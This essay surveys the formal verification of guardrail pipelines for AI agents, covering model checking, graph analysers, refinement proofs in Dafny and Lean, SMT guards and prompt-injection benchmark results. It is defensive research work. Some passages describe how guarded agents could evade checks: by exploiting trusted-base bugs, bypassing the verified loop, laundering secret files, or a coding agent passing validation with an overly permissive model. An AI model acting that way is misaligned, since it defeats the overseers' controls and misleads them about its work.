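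### When the condition is a score

AgentCore rules can also use a classifier's results, as described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). In Jinno's test, a rule forbade any request whose prompt had a violence score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A solver can't work out the score from the text, so, as with an unconstrained verdict, it has to treat the score as a free variable, which can take any value in that range.

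The solver can still find mistakes in the thresholds. Suppose the shop keeps this rule and adds another that permits its complaints team to process messages with a score above 0.5. Every such message also scores above 0.2, so the forbid rule cancels the new one completely. The solver can prove this whatever the score measures, but it can't determine whether a real threat would score above 0.2.

The same text can also get different decisions. In one test, Jinno sent the same violent Japanese sentence four times and the gateway blocked it only three times, probably because its score varied around the threshold. AWS says that Cedar always gives identical requests the same decision. When a rule uses a score, this is true only if the score counts as part of the request.

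The score may also be missing. When Jinno wrote one rule to cover two model providers, the gateway couldn't evaluate it for one of them and refused even harmless prompts. The rule thus failed closed, whereas Cedar ordinarily skips a forbid rule that causes an error. A model of these rules therefore needs a "no score" value that leads to a denial.

If two rules use the same classifier on the same text, the engineer also has to decide whether they share a variable. They can share one if the gateway calls the classifier once and uses the score for both rules. If it calls the classifier twice, the scores may differ, and a proof with a single variable would miss runs that can happen. When the engineer isn't sure, two variables are safer, although they may cause false alarms.

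## Can the model be extracted from the code, and how well do existing tools do?

The rules in the refund assistant's models were written by hand to match a description of the pipeline. This is slow, and the model becomes outdated when the code changes, as HELM's did. For comparison with their own tool, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) modelled an eight-step email-sorting workflow by hand. The model took about 60 lines in the language of the model checker SPIN, and they say in *Agentproof* that such a translation takes hours even for a small workflow. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that their earlier TLA+ models of real systems took months.

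### Letting a coding agent write the model

Cheng and colleagues now leave this work to coding agents. An agent reads the program, writes a TLA+ model and the invariants, and adds logging that records what the program does in real runs. The model checker then tests whether the model permits each recorded run, a check called trace validation. If the refund assistant's log showed a refund before the input verdict and the model did not permit this, the model would be wrong and the agent would have to correct it.

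An agent can pass this test with an inaccurate model, because a model that permits everything can reproduce any recorded run. In one case, the agent repaired a model of replication code by letting it overwrite log entries unconditionally. The repaired model reproduced the recorded run, but it could also delete entries that the real code protects. Specula therefore also checks the repaired model against known invariants and tries to reproduce every violation in the real program.

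Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new, with a median cost of $57 and a median time of 3.7 hours per system. The coding agent's first model needed repairs for all 48 systems. On five of the systems, the same agent found 62 bugs with Specula and 2 without it.

These systems were mostly databases, consensus protocols and concurrency libraries. A guardrail pipeline's control logic is much smaller and should be easier to model. At that price, a team could rebuild its model after every release, which would reduce the drift. But the team would have no guarantee that the model is complete, because the agent decides what to leave out and trace validation covers only the recorded runs. If the agent left out the branch that handles a broken check, and no recorded run included an outage, trace validation would not reveal the gap.

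### When the language has no definition

Extracting a model from code, by hand or automatically, requires knowing exactly what the code means. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* lists the lack of a formal language description among the limitations of Colang 1.0, which is still NeMo's default. The four-line input check is easy to understand without one, but a modeller also needs to know, for instance, what `stop` does when one flow has called another, or what happens when two flows respond to the same event. The answers ultimately depend on the Python code that interprets Colang, which a new release can change.

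Colang 2.0 has been in beta since version 0.9 of the toolkit, and developers can't yet use all of NVIDIA's ready-made guardrails with it. The improvements NVIDIA mentions for Colang 2.0 include parallel flows and asynchronous actions, which make a language harder to model, but not a formal description of the language. By contrast, AWS's Cedar language has a precise definition, which AWS needed to prove its Cedar analyser correct.

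Model extraction has an easier starting point in some agent frameworks. In LangGraph, for example, the developer builds the workflow as an explicit graph of steps and connections, which another program can read before the workflow runs.

### Reading the graph from the framework

Agentproof does this for four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK. It converts each framework's own representation into a common graph and gives every step a kind, such as tool, language model, router or human review. It then runs six structural checks:

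1. Every exit is reachable from the start.
2. Every reachable step can lead to an exit.
3. No step except an exit is a dead end.
4. Every connection out of a router is conditional.
5. The workflow has a human review step.
6. Every tool step names its tools.

One test workflow drafts replies to normal-priority emails but has no connection from the drafting step to the sending step. The third check therefore fails, and Agentproof prints the path to the dead end.

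The fifth check is weak, because a review step anywhere in the workflow satisfies it. A stricter version takes a list of sensitive tools, removes every human review step from the graph, and tests whether any of those tools is still reachable. If one is, some path leads to it without a review. The same method would find a refund that bypasses the input check, but Agentproof has no separate kind of step for guardrail checks.

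### A product search by hand

A policy about order depends on how the workflow reached a step, so searching the graph alone is not enough to check it. Agentproof turns each such policy into a small automaton and runs a product search over pairs of a workflow step and the automaton's state after that step. With *n* steps and *m* automaton states, there are at most *n* × *m* pairs.

Suppose the shop wants a record of each refund before it issues another. In Agentproof's notation, the policy is:

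> tool:refund -> F tool:record

The automaton starts in *idle*. A refund moves it to *waiting*, and a record moves it back to *idle*. Another refund while it is in *waiting* moves it to *violated*, where it stays. Other steps leave its state unchanged.

The workflow has five steps: start, assistant, refund, record and reply. The assistant can issue a refund or send the final reply. After a refund comes the record, and then the assistant continues. Now a developer adds a shortcut that skips the record for refunds below $20 and goes straight back to the assistant. The search finds these pairs:

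| Round | New pair | Reached from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start, *idle* | – |
| 1 | assistant, *idle* | start, *idle* |
| 2 | refund, *waiting* | assistant, *idle* |
| 2 | reply, *idle* | assistant, *idle* |
| 3 | record, *idle* | refund, *waiting* |
| 3 | assistant, *waiting* | refund, *waiting*, by the shortcut |
| 4 | refund, *violated* | assistant, *waiting* |
| 4 | reply, *waiting* | assistant, *waiting* |

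Tracing the violation back gives the counterexample: start, assistant, refund, assistant, refund. Without the shortcut, the search would have ended after five pairs with no violation. The search finds the fault because it visits the refund step in two different states of the automaton. An ordinary graph search would visit that step only once and miss the fault.

In the last row, the conversation has ended with an unrecorded refund, but the automaton is only *waiting*. As Xavier and colleagues define this form of policy, only a second refund before the record breaks it. (Their tool did flag a workflow that lacked a review after drafting an email, so either that workflow has a loop or the code is stricter than the definition.)

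Suppose also that the assistant's code allows only one refund per conversation. The second refund can't happen, but the graph still connects the assistant to the refund step, and Agentproof treats every conditional branch as possible. The counterexample is then a false alarm, and Agentproof doesn't report the single unrecorded refund, which can happen. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often infeasible branches cause false alarms.

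None of the seven forms in Agentproof's policy language directly expresses the refund assistant's first property, that no refund runs before an *allow*. The "until" form accepts only plain events, so it can't express that something does not happen until the check allows it.

### How Agentproof performed

Xavier and colleagues built 18 workflows with 5 to 12 steps each and deliberately included mistakes. Agentproof found structural defects in five: two dead ends, a loop with no way out, a router with unconditional connections and a tool step that named no tools. Ten workflows had no human review step, although at least one of these was low-risk and arguably didn't need one. The product search also found a policy violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. On an artificial graph with 5,000 steps, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds.

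Speed is therefore not a problem. The defect counts are weaker evidence because the same team wrote the workflows, the 15 policies and the policy language. The counts also don't measure how common such mistakes are in real projects.

The extraction also relies on guesswork. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human review step by the word "human" in its name. It would classify a step named "manager_approval" as a language model call and report a missing review. It could also make the more dangerous mistake of counting a step named "human_resources_lookup" as a human review.

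*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction on real projects. Its tool works from source code and covers five frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tool analysed 59 of 60 sampled projects, whereas an older one failed on 29. The new tool also represents guardrails and approvals as separate steps, so the path from an agent to an email tool includes the approval that protects the email tool. To find the fraud check that never runs, such a tool would also need to include the SDK's rules for skipping checks.

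Dantas and colleagues object that static analysis needs a finite graph fixed in advance, while realistic agents mostly plan as they go. This matters less for guardrails, because the developer usually fixes the checks in advance, even if the agent chooses its own tools.

### Faults that the graph doesn't show

A graph can match the code exactly and still leave out the cause of a bug. Chen and colleagues, who described the undelivered jailbreak decision, collected 861 reports from the issue trackers of 13 frameworks. They excluded problems with configuration, the environment or the language model, which left 783 workflow bugs. About a quarter of these were structural, meaning the mistake was visible in the graph. The rest were behavioural: the graph looked right, but a step or a piece of shared data behaved wrongly. The structural share ranged from 16 percent for Microsoft's Agent Framework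 to 49 percent for Haystack.

The APSIS tool therefore adds behavioural labels to the graph. These record, for example, which inputs a step needs, what role it has and how simultaneous writes to shared data combine. APSIS then looks for 12 patterns of known mistakes. One pattern matches when two steps can run at the same time, both write to the same variable, and the later write replaces the earlier one.

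The parallel checks that mask phone and card numbers fit this pattern, as did an example in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, a separate product from NeMo Guardrails. In that example, parallel steps all wrote their summaries to one list, so the program could lose a summary or crash, depending on the timing. The fix was a rule for merging the writes, and a plain graph would not show that rule.

Infeasible branches can cause false alarms here too. Under the published definition, two steps can run at the same time whenever neither leads to the other, so two branches of a router meet this condition even if only one of them ever runs.

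Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows from six frameworks, each paired with its corrected version. APSIS flagged 84 percent of the buggy versions (its recall) and 8 percent of the corrected ones, so 91 percent of its warnings were right (its precision). They also measured recall with the structural patterns alone:

| Kind of bug | Example | Structural patterns only | All patterns |
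|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled or runaway workflow | a loop has no exit | 24% | 81% |
| Broken data handoff | no later step accepts a message | 79% | 84% |
| Misrouted dispatch | a router names a step that doesn't exist | 64% | 88% |
| Corrupted shared state | one parallel write replaces another | 31% | 81% |
| Unwired subflow | a nested workflow never gets its input | 77% | 85% |
| Role or interrupt violation | a request for approval comes before any work | 78% | 89% |
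| All bugs | | 50% | 84% |

The structural patterns found 50 percent of the bugs, more than the one-quarter share in the reports would suggest. This may be partly because APSIS counts mismatched data types as structural. An analyser that checked only the shape of the graph found 17 percent. Agentproof's structural checks also ignore data types, so they would probably find closer to 17 percent than 50.

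Many of the guardrail faults in the earlier sections are also behavioural. A check that fails open, or that inverts the classifier's answer, can sit at the same point in the graph as a correct one. An extractor for guardrail pipelines would need to label each check with what it does on an error, whether it runs before the agent or alongside it, and which effects it covers.

### How far to trust the figures for APSIS

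The alternatives did much worse. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 buggy workflows, and CodeQL, a general code analyser, found 7 percent of the bugs. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) found 77 to 88 percent but also flagged 49 to 67 percent of the corrected versions. When they also had to name the right kind of bug, their recall fell to between 39 and 44 percent. Newer models may do better.

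The benchmark favours APSIS because it contains only bugs that leave a visible difference between the buggy and the corrected graph. The 84 percent recall therefore excludes bugs that this type of tool couldn't find even in principle. APSIS still missed about 22 of the bugs in the benchmark. Its recall was lowest for LangGraph, at 76 percent, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the misses.

The precision also depends on half of the test workflows being buggy. If only 100 of 1,000 workflows had a bug, the same error rates would give 84 correct warnings and 72 false ones, a precision of 54 percent. A developer could still reasonably review such a list, since APSIS takes less than a second per workflow.

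The results on real projects are more convincing. APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories, including five in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit. The maintainers fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other 3. Some were the kind of bug a guardrail developer should worry about. In one project, the final version of an answer went out without passing the reviewer. In another, an approval could resume the wrong run, and in a third, a loop could never reach the code meant to limit its steps.

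### What a clean result means

If APSIS reports nothing, none of its 12 patterns matched. The workflow could still be unsafe, because APSIS doesn't search for every run that could violate a stated property. Developers can add a pattern when they discover a new kind of mistake, but the tool will miss kinds that nobody has described yet.

Agentproof's product search gives a guarantee like that of model checking. Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search finds no violation, no path through the graph violates the policy. The guarantee applies to the program only if the graph matches it, and even then it can fail for parallel steps. If a workflow splits into two parallel branches that each issue a refund, no single path contains both refunds. The policy that requires a record between refunds would pass, even though the program could issue two in a row. A model checker would find this fault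 if its model let the branches take their steps in any order.

Patterns save the developer from writing properties, because some errors, such as a loop with no exit, are mistakes in almost any workflow. But no general pattern can specify that a $600 refund needs a supervisor's approval. A shop could sensibly run the patterns after every change and use model checking for the few properties specific to its business.

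### Faults in the framework itself

Agentproof and APSIS both rely on the framework to run the workflow according to its documented rules, which it doesn't always do. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks. In one bug, AutoGen failed to keep track of the loops in a workflow that had several, so no agent ran and the workflow ended early. A model extracted from the developer's graph would show the agents running, even if the graph was correct.

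About 20 percent of the bugs were in the part of the framework that coordinates agents and workflows, but faulty coordination, such as wrong routing or a wrong stopping condition, was the root cause of only 3.9 percent (16 bugs). Classified by symptom, 4.9 percent made steps run in the wrong order, stop early or continue when they shouldn't. In another 3.4 percent, the framework silently ignored a setting, which would be serious if that setting made the agent wait for a check.

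These shares suggest that relatively few framework bugs would directly invalidate a proof about a workflow. But they don't give the probability that a particular pipeline will run into one, and Zhang and colleagues could count only bugs that had been reported and fixed.

Bugs that cause no error message are easier to overlook, and estimates of how common they are differ widely. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, collected 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks. In a sample of 1,000, 76 percent described incorrect behaviour, such as a wrong or missing result, and only 5.5 percent described a crash. Zhang and colleagues classed 54 percent of their bugs as crashes or errors. The figures differ partly because Zhang and colleagues include every exception, while Zhu and colleagues count a failure as a crash only if it stops the program or its core functions.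 Users' mistakes in configuring the frameworks or calling their programming interfaces caused about a third of the reports in Zhu and colleagues' sample, so their figures overstate the problems in the frameworks' own code.

*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) searches for hidden faults directly by generating valid but unusual inputs and comparing the results with the documented behaviour. This can reveal a wrong answer even when the framework raises no error. The tool found 40 previously unknown bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, of which the developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Issue trackers therefore probably undercount the faults in these frameworks.

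A team can't find these faults by checking its workflow model more thoroughly, because the model describes what the framework is supposed to do. The team could compare the model with logs of real runs, as Specula does, or use a runtime whose code has been verified.

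## How can a proof about the model be carried over to the running program?

A proof about a model applies to a program only if the program behaves as the model does. If the refund assistant's model waits for an *allow* but its code does not, a refund can run unchecked even though the proof is correct. OpenClaw warns of this gap between its TLA+ models and the TypeScript code they describe. No automatic test checks that the two match, and the repository that held the models is no longer publicly reachable.

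Comparing the model with logs, as Specula does, reveals a mismatch only if it occurs in a recorded run. A stronger method is to prove that the program can never take a step that the model forbids. Another is to skip the separate model and use the verified rules themselves to check each action at run time.

### Refinement, step by step

A refinement proof shows that every step of the program corresponds to a step the model permits. For example, the model of a small part of the refund assistant has two variables, which record the input verdict and whether the refund has run. While the verdict is *none*, a step may change it to *allow*, *block* or *error*. The refund may run only if the verdict is *allow*.

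The program has no variable called "verdict". It stores the classifier's raw response, which should contain a field named `flagged`. It also has a variable `refund_sent` and writes to a log. The engineer therefore starts by mapping the program's states to the model's:

| Stored response | Verdict in the model |
|---|---|
| no response yet | none |
| `flagged` is false | allow |
| `flagged` is true | block |
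| `flagged` is missing or unreadable | error |

The variable `refund_sent` maps directly to the model's refund variable, and the model ignores the log.

At the start, the program has no response and has sent no refund, which matches the model's starting state. The engineer then has to show that each program step maps either to a step the model permits or to no change at all:

- Storing the response changes the verdict from *none* to one of the other three values, which the model permits.
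- Writing to the log changes nothing in the model.
- Sending the refund changes the refund from *no* to *yes*, which the model permits only if the verdict is *allow*.

If the programmer wrote the condition for sending as "`flagged` is not true", the program can send the refund after an unreadable response or before any response has arrived. In the model, the verdict in these cases is *error* or *none*. The model has no step that sends a refund with either verdict, so the proof fails at that line. If the condition is "`flagged` is false", the proof succeeds.

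Once every step matches, any run of the program translates into a run of the model. The model checker has shown that no run of the model contains a refund without an *allow*, so no run of the program does either. A guarantee that something eventually happens doesn't carry over in this way. For example, a program that only wrote to its log would pass the same refinement proof without ever answering a customer.

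### The containment theorem

Moon and Varshney use refinement to verify PocketFlow for any actions the language model may return. Their policy restricts the agent's files and tools and limits how many steps it can take.

The proof connects a simple model of safe behaviour to a detailed model of PocketFlow's main loop, which receives each action and carries it out or rejects it. Each step has a state before, an action, an event such as reading a file, and a state after. When the loop rejects an action, the event is "no effect". Three conditions must hold:

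1. The starting states of the simple model and the loop match.
2. From any pair of matching states, whatever step the loop takes, the simple model can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the resulting states match again.
3. If the simple model's step satisfies its policy, the loop's matching step satisfies the loop's policy.

The third condition is needed because the matching may lose detail. If the simple model recorded that the agent had read a file but not which file, a permitted read in the simple model could match a read of the password file in the loop.

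The theorem also assumes that the simple model satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions, which Dafny proves by induction. Given these assumptions, the loop satisfies its own policy no matter what chooses the actions.

To see why, take any run of the loop. The starting states match, so the simple model has a step that matches the loop's first one. The states after that step match too, so the same argument applies to the next step, and so on. This produces a run of the simple model with the same actions as the loop's run. Every step of the model's run satisfies the policy, because the assumption covers all sequences of actions. By the third condition, every step of the loop's run does too.

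The argument does not depend on how the AI chooses its actions, so it holds for a hostile AI as well as a helpful one. Dafny has checked the theorem and the conditions for PocketFlow. Dafny also generates Python from a verified version of the loop, and the guarantee applies to that generated program rather than PocketFlow's original code.

The detailed model leaves out concurrency and timing. This is a serious limitation for guardrails because the model can't represent a race between a check and a tool call, like the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK.

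### One interface for every effect

To apply the theorem to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney must assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that every outside effect passes through the verified loop. An agent that could call Python directly or open a network connection itself would bypass the loop. They also recommend running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a process can reach. But sandboxes depend on the operating system, and in April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

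An approved tool that runs shell commands weakens the guarantee, as a general database tool does, because the proof covers the call to the tool but not what the command does.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each such command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. From these records, the system infers actions such as "copy this file" or "upload that file" and checks them against a policy written in Lean. If the policy allows the actions, the system keeps the changes and sends the traffic. It also tracks where data goes, so the agent can't get a secret file past the policy by copying it to a file with a harmless name.

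There is no proof that the inference itself is correct. Sistla and colleagues tested it with fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, and with an AI agent that tried to evade it. These tests exposed gaps, such as the system's failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. The team fixed these gaps, but others may remain.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply and that the proof does not itself cover. For PocketFlow, it consists of:

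- the policy;
- the definitions of which states and events match;
- the assumption that every effect passes through the loop;
- the code that turns the language model's raw output into a typed action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The language model, its training and its prompts are not on the list.

A trusted base can contain mistakes. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean. An AI agent fuzzed it more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, on which every Lean program relies, and a way to crash the library through an unverified file parser.

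Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean's compiled code for one function that extracts part of a text could return a different result from the function's logical definition. Anyone who allowed Lean to use compiled code in a proof could therefore prove a false statement, although Lean's core proof checker had no flaw. Lean's developers corrected the mismatch within five days.

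Such a fault could affect a guardrail even if none of its proofs used compiled code. *LEANGUARD* rejects proofs that rely on non-standard assumptions, but it runs its policies as compiled code. If a policy used a function with this kind of mismatch, the guard might allow a call that it was proved to deny.

### Specifications that require too little

A proof is also worth little if the specification is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires the result to be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, so Dafny accepts it, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

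This is easy to overlook when a language model writes both the program and the specification. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for a set of simple coding tasks, using an earlier team's method. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of them. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent stated no requirement on the result, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a separately defined specification. These figures partly reflect the method, because the example in its prompt has no such requirement. A requirement written directly into the program can also be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

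Moon and Varshney also had language models write their specifications and proofs. A language model that has seen the code may simply restate what the code does, which makes the specification a tautology. They therefore gave the step that writes the safety property only a description of the interface and a template, and prevented later steps from changing the property. The result then had to pass three "gates":

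1. Dafny can read and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
2. The proof fails if the pipeline guts it, by reducing the inductive invariant to a basic check that the data is well formed and emptying the supporting proofs. If Dafny still accepted it, the specification would be demanding almost nothing.
3. The proof fails if a language model inserts a plausible mistake into it.

They tried this on two workflows, running each once with the code visible to the language model and once with it hidden. All four runs passed every gate, and Dafny completed every proof, taking at most 2.5 seconds per workflow path. But one of the proved properties was trivially true. Its workflow read documents from an approved list, while the template only had fields for tool calls. When the language model could see the code, it identified the mismatch and left the record of tool calls blank. "Every recorded tool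 call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded, and no property covered which documents the agent read. When the model couldn't see the code, it treated each document as a tool call, so the property did check the documents but mislabeled them as tool calls.

Hiding the code therefore helped, but not with tautological specifications, the problem it was meant to prevent. In the workflow that fitted the template, the specification was not tautological even when the language model had seen the code. The experiment covered only two workflows, so it can't show how often either problem occurs.

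The gates missed the empty property because they alter only the proof and don't test whether each property applies to anything. Moon and Varshney suggest adding such a test, which is easy with a model checker. For the refund assistant, the engineer can check the property "no refund ever runs", which should produce a counterexample. If it doesn't, "no refund runs without an *allow*" is true only because the model never issues refunds.

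*VerusEval* (2026) proposes a more thorough test of generated specifications for Rust programs. It compares each one with a trusted specification in both directions to find out whether it is too weak or too strong. This works on a benchmark, where a trusted specification is available, but a team that already had one wouldn't need to generate another.

### Checking every call with Lean

*LEANGUARD* avoids the gap between model and code in a different way, by running the verified policy itself. It intercepts each tool call and looks up the relevant facts in the business's own database and in a log of earlier events. Text from the agent or its tools doesn't count as evidence, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a note that the customer has already agreed. The decision combines permits (P), requirements (R) and forbids (F):

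> allow = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors

The last term makes the guard fail closed. Cedar skips a forbid rule that causes an error, but *LEANGUARD* denies the call if it can't evaluate every relevant rule.

The policy language also has a separate definition in temporal logic. Lean has checked a proof that, for every policy and every history, the guard's decision agrees with that definition. At run time the guard only has to evaluate the rules, without proving anything new.

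The researchers tested the guard with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, simulated customers ask a shop, an airline or a telephone company for help with 278 tasks. DTap tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent harmful instructions directly or hides them in material it reads. In the guarded runs below, the agent received an explanation whenever the guard denied a call:

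| Benchmark | Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | forbidden calls that changed something | at least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench | tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap | direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap | indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap | ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero in the first row was inevitable because the same rules define forbidden calls and block them. A language model judge, which is a more independent measure, flagged violations of the original English policy in 9.7 percent of unguarded conversations and 6.5 percent of guarded ones. Some of the remaining cases involved requirements missing from the formal rules, and others were the judge's mistakes.

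The overall drop in completed τ²-bench tasks is not statistically significant, but the success rate on the shop's tasks fell by 7.9 percentage points. Explaining denials seems to help, since only 68.9 percent of tasks were completed when the guard denied calls without giving a reason.

The DTap set-up was very strict. Agents had permission to read but not to write, so the guard also blocked bookings, trades and emails that customers wanted. Agents completed some tasks only without the guard. About half of these were medical tasks in which the guard had refused to register the patient. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely need writes. Agents completed about 75 percent of the ordinary telecom tasks with or without the guard, and the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

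*LEANGUARD* can also search for a permitted version of a blocked call. For 88 of 252 τ²-bench calls it had blocked for a wrong value, such as the wrong payment method, it found a provably acceptable correction, typically in 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran this search only after the conversations had ended, so it is unclear how much it would help agents in practice.

### Translating an action into logic

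Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, check each action with an SMT solver, Z3. The agent submits its action as structured data, and ordinary code translates it into a formula. Z3 then determines whether the following can all be true together:

> current state ∧ action ∧ safety rules

The system blocks any action that contradicts its rules. For example, if the daily limit is 500 and 400 has already been sent, it blocks a transfer of 200. Because the check counts earlier transfers, an attacker can't evade the limit by splitting a large payment into small ones. In a small set of test cases, the system blocked every attack and no legitimate action, and the Z3 solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

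The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in a safe state, and each permitted action leads to another safe state. The proof assumes what Wu and colleagues call "structured intent fidelity", which means that the action does exactly what the formula describes and has no other effects.

That assumption can fail. Suppose the agent has sent 400 and requests a transfer of 100, but the bank adds a fee of 5 that the formula omits. Z3 finds no contradiction, and the total reaches 505. Adding the fee as an unknown wouldn't be enough, because Z3 could satisfy the formula by setting the fee to zero. The system would have to permit the action only if Z3 proved that it couldn't break a rule.

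The safety rules need a faithful translation too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing systems typically use a language model to translate English policies into formal ones and don't validate the result. Full validation may not be possible, because the English is often ambiguous. Wu and colleagues have people write the rules, but acknowledge that an agent could exploit the gap left by any rule those people forget.

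### Proofs, checks and assumptions compared

| System | Proved once | Checked on each call | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow in Dafny | the loop obeys its policy for every sequence of actions | the file's location, the tool's name and the number of steps | every effect passes through the loop |
| Lean policies | the guard's decision matches the policy's definition for every history | all relevant rules, using the database and the log | the facts are accurate, and every call that matters passes through the guard |
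| Z3 check | on paper, permitted actions keep the state safe | whether the action contradicts the safety rules | the formula captures everything the action does, and the agent can't bypass the check |

The PocketFlow loop checks actions at run time too, and the proof shows that those checks are sufficient for its policy. The Lean proof covers any policy, so a shop can change its rules without proving the guard again. But that proof doesn't show that the new rules achieve what the shop wants.

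Sistla and colleagues partly fill this gap by proving in Lean that seven general properties follow from their policy, which has 24 rules and many exceptions. One property is that data marked as secret never enters the agent's context, however long the run. A person can review these seven properties more easily than the rules.

A guard that can only permit or block actions can't force one to happen, so it can't guarantee the refund assistant's fourth property, that every run ends in a delivered reply or a refusal.

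### "Independent of alignment"

Moon and Varshney say their guarantee doesn't depend on alignment, that is, on whether the AI's goals match those of its developers and users. The theorem is independent of alignment, but its assumptions may not be. An agent that wants to escape its restrictions has a reason to look for bugs in the trusted base, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them. Moon and Varshney reply that the match between specification and code doesn't get worse as AI improves. But a bug that has been there for years becomes more dangerous once an agent can find it overnight, as one did in Lean's runtime.

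The guarantee also covers only harms that a policy can express as typed actions, such as sending data to an unapproved address, making an excessive payment, deleting protected files or switching off monitoring. It does not cover lies, manipulation or bad medical advice. Some harms involve a permitted action with harmful content, such as writing malicious code to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2 percent of the agent runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in another required inspecting content in a way that no formal monitor can.

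The DTap results show the same limit. In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite *LEANGUARD*, the guard allowed no calls that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's text, for example when it misreported a bill or asked for passport details under a false pretext. For customer service and travel attacks that the benchmark scored solely on the agent's text, the success rate fell only from 41.0 to 30.2 percent.

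## What does a proof guarantee when the verdicts come from learned classifiers?

A shop that has verified its refund assistant might want to conclude that the assistant never sends a customer an unacceptable reply. The argument would go like this:

1. The pipeline delivers a reply only if the output check has allowed it.
2. If the output check allows a reply, the reply is acceptable.
3. Therefore the pipeline never delivers an unacceptable reply.

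The argument is valid, so the conclusion is true if both premises are. Model checking can establish premise 1, which is the assistant's second property, and a refinement proof can extend it to the code. Premise 2 is about the classifier, and it is false if the classifier ever allows something it should have blocked. The proof therefore doesn't establish the conclusion.

An engineer can see this in the model by adding a variable, *acceptable*, which becomes *yes* or *no* when the language model finishes its draft. No rule in the control logic may read this variable, because the real code has only the check's verdict to go on. The shop's conclusion is then:

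> G (delivered ⇒ acceptable)

When verdicts are unconstrained, the model checker soon finds a counterexample in which the language model drafts an unacceptable reply, the output check allows it, and the pipeline delivers it. Real classifiers make this mistake, so the counterexample is not a false alarm.

The engineer could remove the counterexample by assuming premise 2, G (output = allow ⇒ acceptable). The checker would then prove the conclusion, but only for a classifier that never allows anything unacceptable.

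### What the proof does establish

Without any assumption about the classifier, the proof supports a conditional statement:

> G ((delivered ∧ ¬acceptable) ⇒ output = allow)

If an unacceptable reply goes out, the output check must have allowed it. This follows from premise 1 alone. Customers therefore can't receive more unacceptable replies than the classifier wrongly allows, and when one does get through, the shop knows to examine the classifier.

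For the refund assistant, the proof guarantees three things. Every path to a guarded effect passes through the check that guards it. A block stops every later step, although it can't undo a refund that has already run. An error or a missing answer never counts as approval.

The verdict must also apply to the text the customer receives. If other software edits the reply after the check, or adds unchecked reasoning to it as NeMo's IORails engine can, the classifier may have correctly allowed the original text. The shop would then blame the classifier for a fault in the pipeline.

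### What an interlocking proof takes for granted

Railway proofs are conditional in the same way. Iliasov and colleagues' plain-English version of SafeCap's rule about moving points requires all the track over the points to be "proved clear", which in practice means that the detectors report it clear. SafeCap therefore proves that the interlocking never moves points while a section over them *reads* as occupied, but not that a train on the section always produces that reading.

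SafeCap's safety argument assumes that the wiring of each input matches the function it has in the data. The separate safety cases for the hardware and wiring have to cover that assumption. If an installer connected an input to the wrong detector, every SafeCap proof would still be correct, but the points could move under a train.

The parts of the two systems correspond closely:

| Railway | Refund assistant |
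|---|---|
| whether a train is on the section | whether the reply is acceptable |
| the detector's reading | the classifier's verdict |
| the interlocking's rules | the control logic |
| "occupied" with no train there | a block on a harmless reply |
| "clear" with a train there | an *allow* for an unacceptable reply |

The last row is the dangerous case in both columns. Railway engineers have worked on it far longer than guardrail developers, and their usual detector is an example of how they handle it.

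### Why a broken wire reads as "occupied"

A track circuit sends an electric current along one rail of a section of track, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) and back along the other rail. The current holds the relay up, which means "clear". When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay and the relay drops, which means "occupied".

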